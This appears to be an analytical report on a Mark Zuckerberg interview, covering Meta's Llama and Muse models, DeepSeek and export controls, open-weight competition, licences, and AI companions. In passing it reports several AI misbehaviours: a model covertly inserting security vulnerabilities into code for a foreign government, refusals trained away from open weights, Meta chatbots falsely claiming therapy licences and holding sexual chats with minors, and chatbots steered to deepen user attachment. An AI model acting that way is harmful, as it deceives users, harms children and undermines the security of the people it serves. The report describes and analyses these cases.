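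DeepSeek did train V3 on such chips. The H800 is a version of Nvidia's H100 with slower connections between chips, which matters because a mixture-of-experts model constantly sends tokens to experts on other chips. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company's engineers dealt with this by scheduling the work so that chips kept calculating while data was in transit, and by writing their own code for moving data between machines. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process and take up less memory.

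One objection is that the controls may have pushed DeepSeek to become more efficient. V3's final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. That excludes the cost of earlier research and experiments, but it is still very little. Training computation is roughly proportional to active parameters multiplied by tokens. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. If Behemoth, with 288 billion active parameters, was trained on all 30 trillion tokens of Meta's data, it took about 16 times as much computation. Meta needed Behemoth as the teacher for Maverick, which performed about as well as V3. DeepSeek could also use its more efficient methods on any better chips it obtained later.

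This does not prove that the controls backfired. With more and faster chips, DeepSeek might have found the same efficiencies and also trained a larger model. Zuckerberg's explanation for DeepSeek's lack of image input is weaker. Alibaba faced the same controls and already had a vision model, Qwen2.5-VL, which it used to extract text from documents for Qwen3's training. DeepSeek's focus on text may have been partly a choice.

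Zuckerberg was more worried about electricity. He said China was bringing more power online, and that the US would be at "a significant disadvantage" unless it made it easier to build data centres and produce energy. He gave no figures. Meta builds data centres, so it would benefit from the changes he wanted.

### Values and hidden vulnerabilities

Patel also asked why it mattered whether developers built on American models, given how easily they could switch. Zuckerberg answered that models "encode values and ways of thinking about the world". He said Meta had an early version of Llama working in another language, which he thought was French, and native speakers said it sounded like an American who had learned French. Its grammar was fine, but its outlook seemed American. He said some Chinese models that Meta had tested also had certain values built in, and that light extra training would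 not remove them.

His other concern was that if a company used a model with ties to a foreign government to write software or secure its systems, the model could insert vulnerabilities for that country's intelligence services to exploit later. Zuckerberg presented this as a future risk and gave no example of it happening.

Both concerns affect distillation, because a student model can pick up its teacher's values along with its abilities. Zuckerberg called distilling from a foreign model's general language "quite fraught". He thought it was much safer in areas where a computer can check the answers, such as mathematics, because a correct solution leaves little room for ideology. He was "pretty confident" that developers could distil reasoning ability securely if they filtered the code and had experts look for bad behaviour afterwards.

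This works better for mathematics than for code, because a program can pass every test of what it should do and still contain a weakness that nobody thought to test for. Zuckerberg counted coding among the checkable areas but also saw the greatest danger there, so catching these weaknesses depends mostly on the security filters. His argument also applies to American models used abroad, as the French example shows.

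### American and Chinese open-weight models in late 2026

Chinese companies still make the best open-weight models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an Artificial Analysis index designed to track progress over time. On 3 December 2026, the top open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with 337 points. The best American one was Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, with 323. The best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had 368.

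Raschka also measured the gap in days by looking up when a closed model first reached each score. Kimi was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo was 177, which puts the American open-weight leader nearly three months behind the Chinese one. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024.

The licences have become more alike. Lambert notes that companies selling access to Moonshot's Kimi K3 need a separate agreement once they pass $20 million in revenue, the same threshold Meta set for Muse Spark Open. DeepSeek still uses the MIT licence.

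American companies' adoption of Chinese models is harder to measure. OpenRouter's data comes closest to a record of commercial use, though not all its customers are American. Among open-weight models on OpenRouter, Chinese models' share of the text processed rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. These figures exclude closed models and companies that run open-weight models on their own machines.

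Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* that Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August 2026, while Hugging Face counted 227 million for Meta so far that year. Rai also wrote that export controls did not seem to be slowing China's developers.

Researchers have also moved toward Chinese models. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that Chinese models made up 60.5% of the open-weight choices in scientific papers that used a single model family. But when Lambert and Brand compared new models with others of similar size, they found exceptionally fast adoption for two American models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of the norm for its size.

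## What did Zuckerberg say about open source and AI companions, and how has it held up?

Zuckerberg told Patel that Meta had to keep releasing open models because other companies might stop if Meta stopped. Meta then went 16 months without an open successor to Llama 4, but other companies kept releasing open models. Since August 2026, Meta has released open weights again, but not for its most capable model.

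His remarks on AI companions drew more attention at the time. The friendship figures he quoted do not match surveys well, and research gives only limited support to his hope that companions will help lonely people.

### Why Meta released open models

Zuckerberg described open releases as a by-product of work Meta needed to do anyway. "We build what we want, and then we open-source it," he said. Meta had chosen the sizes of Scout and Maverick to suit its own servers and to keep its voice assistant quick. When Patel asked whether Meta could use other companies' open models instead, Zuckerberg replied that none of them was exactly what Meta wanted. Developers can retrain a downloaded model, but they can't change its architecture and size, which affect speed and cost. He was happy for a Meta team to use Claude for a development tool if Claude was better.

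He also doubted that other companies would keep releasing open models. He cited Android, Google's phone operating system, which started out open and became "more and more closed" once it had no real open competitor. He suspected that some AI companies released open models only to compete with Meta, since they had kept their models closed before Meta opened Llama.

Meta's own commitment to open source had always been conditional. In *Mark Zuckerberg — Llama 3, $10B models, Caesar Augustus, & 1 GW datacenters* (April 2024), Patel asked whether Meta would give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg said. He expected Meta to spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so if outside developers found a way to run the models 10% more cheaply, Meta would save billions. Meta had already lowered its hardware costs this way. It published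 its server designs, suppliers standardised on them, and the higher volumes brought prices down.

Zuckerberg gave two reasons why Meta might stop open-sourcing its models. A model might have a dangerous new ability whose harms Meta could not mitigate, or it might become "more of the product itself", in which case giving it away would help competitors sell the same thing.

Companies train models to refuse harmful requests, and Patel pressed him on the danger that anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Zuckerberg agreed, but said it might be just as dangerous for one institution to have a much more powerful AI than everyone else. In computer security, he argued, an attacker with a weak AI will have less success against a system that a stronger AI protects. Patel asked what would happen if biological weapons did not work like that. Zuckerberg said he was not sure that everything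 did, and suggested leaving some knowledge out of the training data.

### Open and closed models since Llama 4

Zuckerberg sounded more cautious three months after the second interview. In his July 2025 letter, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the company would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose’*, read this as a sign that Meta might scale back its open releases. Zuckerberg had used similar wording with Patel in 2024, but the decisions that followed the letter support her reading.

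| Date | Model | Weights | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Open | Meta's Llama licence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed | None for the weights |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| October 2026 | Muse Wonder | Closed | None for the weights |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters (42 billion active) | Open | Meta's Muse licence |

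Quartz (2026) reported that Meta was keeping Muse Spark proprietary but hoped to open later versions. On launch day, Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). He kept that promise four months later with Muse Glimmer, which Meta distilled from its larger Muse models.

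The time between Llama 4 and Glimmer was a partial test of the Android argument. If other companies had been releasing open models only because of Meta, some should have stopped. Instead, OpenAI published two open-weight language models in August 2025, the week after Zuckerberg's letter and its first since 2019. Chinese companies released so many open models that Lambert (2026, *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*) counted more than 20 that were better than any Western open model before October 2026. But Meta never said it had given up on open models, so its rivals may have expected it to return.

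Meta now releases a strong open model and keeps a stronger one closed. Lambert ranks Muse Wonder behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks, and level with the best from OpenAI and Google. He thinks Muse Spark Open is probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. Meta had already launched version 1.3 by the time Muse Spark Open came out. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, cited security and performance in explaining the company's approach.

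Zuckerberg's commercial condition from 2024 may also matter. Meta now offers developers access to its Muse models through its own service, which makes them more of a product than Llama was. Meta therefore has an obvious reason not to give its best model to companies that would sell the same access.

This fits awkwardly with *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Zuckerberg published in August 2026. In it, he called AI labs training powerful models and keeping them for themselves "the most dangerous scenario." He could reply that Meta is not keeping Muse Wonder for itself, because he plans to give everyone free or affordable use of Meta's AI. But people who use a model through Meta's service depend on Meta's rules and prices. In 2024 he complained about Meta's own dependence of this kind on Apple and Google, which could tell it what it was allowed to build.

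Meta has done more about safety procedures. Patel suggested in 2024 that Meta write down in advance which dangers would stop a release, and Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" on existential risks. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says the model met the thresholds in the company's risk framework. According to the August essay, Meta's independent directors will approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. This is a limited check on Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes that elect the board. Users can also still train away the extra safety training, so Patel's original objection remains.

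### The licence

Patel challenged Llama's licence terms. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently joked that OpenAI's coming open model would have no silly rule against services with more than 700 million users. Llama's licence had such a rule. Patel also raised Llama's labelling and naming requirements, which DeepSeek's MIT licence did not have.

"I don't consider the license to be onerous," Zuckerberg said. He said complaints about the license's user limit came mainly from "open-source purists", not from companies that had decided against Llama because of it. Meta had spent billions of dollars on the models, and he thought cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon should at least talk to it before reselling them. He had been more specific in 2024, when he said that Meta wanted a share of their revenue and already had deals with the major ones for Llama 2.

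The limit affected very few companies, because it applied only to those that already had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model. A start-up that grew past that number later did not need permission. Llama 4's use policy also withheld the licence from individuals and companies based in the European Union, a broader restriction that Patel did not mention.

Zuckerberg said Meta would reconsider Llama's licence if it was putting people off and there were many other great open models. There were soon plenty of alternatives. Meta released Muse Glimmer under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, but gave the much larger Muse Spark Open a licence that is stricter than Llama's in one important way. According to Lambert, companies that deploy the model need a separate agreement if their whole business earns more than $20 million a month, or $240 million a year. Thousands of companies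 earn that much, while only a handful have the 700 million users that trigger the same requirement in Llama's licence.

The new licence also requires a "Built with Muse" label and compliance with a use policy. Its conditions extend to the model's outputs, so Lambert thinks it is legally unclear whether developers can safely train other models on them. In his August essay, by contrast, Zuckerberg defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

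The terms may matter less in practice than they appear to. Lambert says that almost nobody complies with such labelling rules, that Meta will probably pursue only flagrant violations, and that licences have not so far determined which models people adopt. He still considers the terms an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win developers back.

### Did open models become the most used?

Zuckerberg told Patel that 2025 was "generally on track" to be the year open models overtook closed ones as the most used. He did not say how he was measuring use. Download counts cannot settle the question because closed models cannot be downloaded.

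The available usage data points against him. *State of AI* (Aubakirova et al., 2025) analysed 100 trillion tokens of traffic on OpenRouter and found that open-weight models' share had grown to about a third by late 2025. *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Menlo Ventures, 2025) put their share among businesses at 11%, down from 19% a year earlier. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which sells closed models, but its estimate would have to be far too low for the true share to be a majority. Both sources miss some companies that run open models on their own machines.

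Zuckerberg's best argument would be the popularity of Meta's own assistant, but even that no longer works, because Meta moved the assistant to Muse Spark, a closed model, in April 2026. In 2025 the assistant ran on Llama, and Zuckerberg said almost a billion people used it each month, so counting people instead of tokens or spending would have made open models look much more popular.

By August 2026, Zuckerberg was claiming less for open source, writing in his essay that it "will make up a large percent of global AI use". That month, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026) described the American market as increasingly dominated by closed-source companies.

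### AI-written code and a fast takeoff

Discussing coding agents for Llama research, Zuckerberg guessed that AI would write most of the code for "these efforts" in 12 to 18 months, or by October 2026. The podcast episode's title broadens this to most of Meta's code. He meant agents that could take a goal, run tests and fix problems, and he excluded autocomplete. Meta's agents can now do such work. When it released Muse Spark Open, Meta said it had used the model to fix bugs and build new features in an iPhone app. That makes the forecast plausible, but it does not show what share of Meta's research code AI writes. The August essay gives no figure either, only the claim that engineers build apps "in a fraction of the time". By then Meta had also replaced Llama with Muse.

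Patel asked why Meta bothered with consumer products if automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones. Zuckerberg found the idea "pretty compelling" but expected other bottlenecks to slow it down. A large data centre needs chips, a building, permits and a power supply, which take time to get even with better code. People also need time to learn how to use AI assistants.

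His most concrete example came from Meta's advertising team, which had tried to automate coming up with experiments. The team already had more good ideas than it could test. Each test needed computing power and hundreds of thousands or millions of users, so even Meta's 3.5 billion users were not enough to try everything. More ideas from an AI would not help unless they were better than the best human ideas already waiting to be tested.

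Zuckerberg has since taken self-improving AI more seriously. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta's systems had begun to improve themselves, and SiliconANGLE's *Zuckerberg outlines Meta’s vision for AI superintelligence* (2025) quotes him calling the improvement "slow for now, but undeniable". In the August 2026 essay he considered a system that could get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt. Such a system could surpass all other systems combined while using a fraction of the world's computing power. This weakens his argument about construction, because a lab could make large gains without building anything. His point about experiments still holds, since the system would need to test its ideas.

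### Friends, therapists and "reward hacking"

Patel asked how to make sure that people's relationships with AI were healthy. Zuckerberg said companies should keep asking that question, but warned against deciding in advance which uses were bad. "People are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives," he said. He added that when he thought something was bad and the people doing it found it valuable, they usually turned out to be right. He also said many people already used Meta AI to rehearse difficult conversations with a partner or a boss.

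Zuckerberg's most widely repeated statistic was that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more", perhaps 15. His default answer to critics who asked whether AI would replace in-person contact was "probably not". He said physical connections were better in many ways "when you can have them", but that many people were lonelier than they wanted to be. He expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society found words for why they were valuable.

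Surveys suggest his first number is too low. The Pew Research Center (2023), in *What does friendship look like in America?*, found that 8% of adults had no close friends, 53% had between one and four, and 38% had five or more. Those figures cover only close friends, and Zuckerberg was talking about anyone people would consider a friend, so the total should be higher still. In *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends*, 404 Media said the closest match it could find was a 2024 survey of men for Talkspace, an online therapy company, which reported an average of five general friends, three close friends and two best friends.

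The claim that people want 15 friends is weaker. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and Holmstrom, 2024) found that about three-quarters of the people surveyed were satisfied with how many friends they had, though more than 40% wanted to be closer to them. Zuckerberg was right that many people want more connection, but most of them seem to lack time and closeness with the friends they already have.

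Patel's sharpest question came from a demonstration of Orion, Meta's prototype augmented-reality glasses, in which short videos scrolled at the edge of his vision while he sat at a breakfast table. He worried about people "getting totally reward-hacked by our technology". In AI research, reward hacking means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure was supposed to capture. Patel meant that technology could satisfy people's momentary desires and leave them worse off. Zuckerberg replied that the scene only demonstrated multitasking, that people would not want such clutter, and that good glasses should "get out of the way".

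This did not answer the point Patel had just made, that people who spend hours on TikTok might not say they are happy about it. If so, heavy use is poor evidence that a product is good for someone. Zuckerberg relies on that evidence both in trusting people's choices and in planning to judge Meta's models partly by what users do.

### Meta's chatbots and children

404 Media criticised Zuckerberg for talking about virtual therapists as if only other companies offered them. Users of Meta's AI Studio had created many such chatbots, and the outlet had just reported that some made up credentials and falsely claimed to be licensed. The Wall Street Journal had also found Meta's chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. A Meta spokesperson accused the Journal's reporters of forcing "fringe" scenarios. Meta had closed AI Studio to minors by the time 404 Media's article appeared.

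More serious evidence came in August 2025, when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters published *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids*. He had obtained internal standards, approved by Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff, that allowed chatbots to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine, but called the examples erroneous and removed them after Reuters asked about the document. In January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a new version with parental controls.

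The Reuters report is about Meta's written policy, so Meta could not dismiss it as the result of a few contrived conversations. It also shows a weakness in the principle Zuckerberg gave Patel, that people know what is valuable to them. This is much less convincing for children, and he made no exception for them.

### Do AI companions reduce loneliness?

In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube videos did not reduce it. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit. But the longest experiment lasted a week, which is too short to show whether people go on to see their friends less.

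Longer studies are less encouraging. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it most each day were lonelier at the end, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. Heavy use may not have caused this, because participants chose how much to use it and lonely people may have talked to it more. The researchers assigned the type of conversation at random, so there is better evidence that discussing personal topics slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended conversation. Everyone used the chatbot, so the study cannot show how they would have felt without one.

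In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with more than 3,500 people, varying how strongly a chatbot was steered to form a relationship with the user. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, yet grew more attached to them and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. This combination of growing attachment and declining enjoyment is close to what Patel feared.
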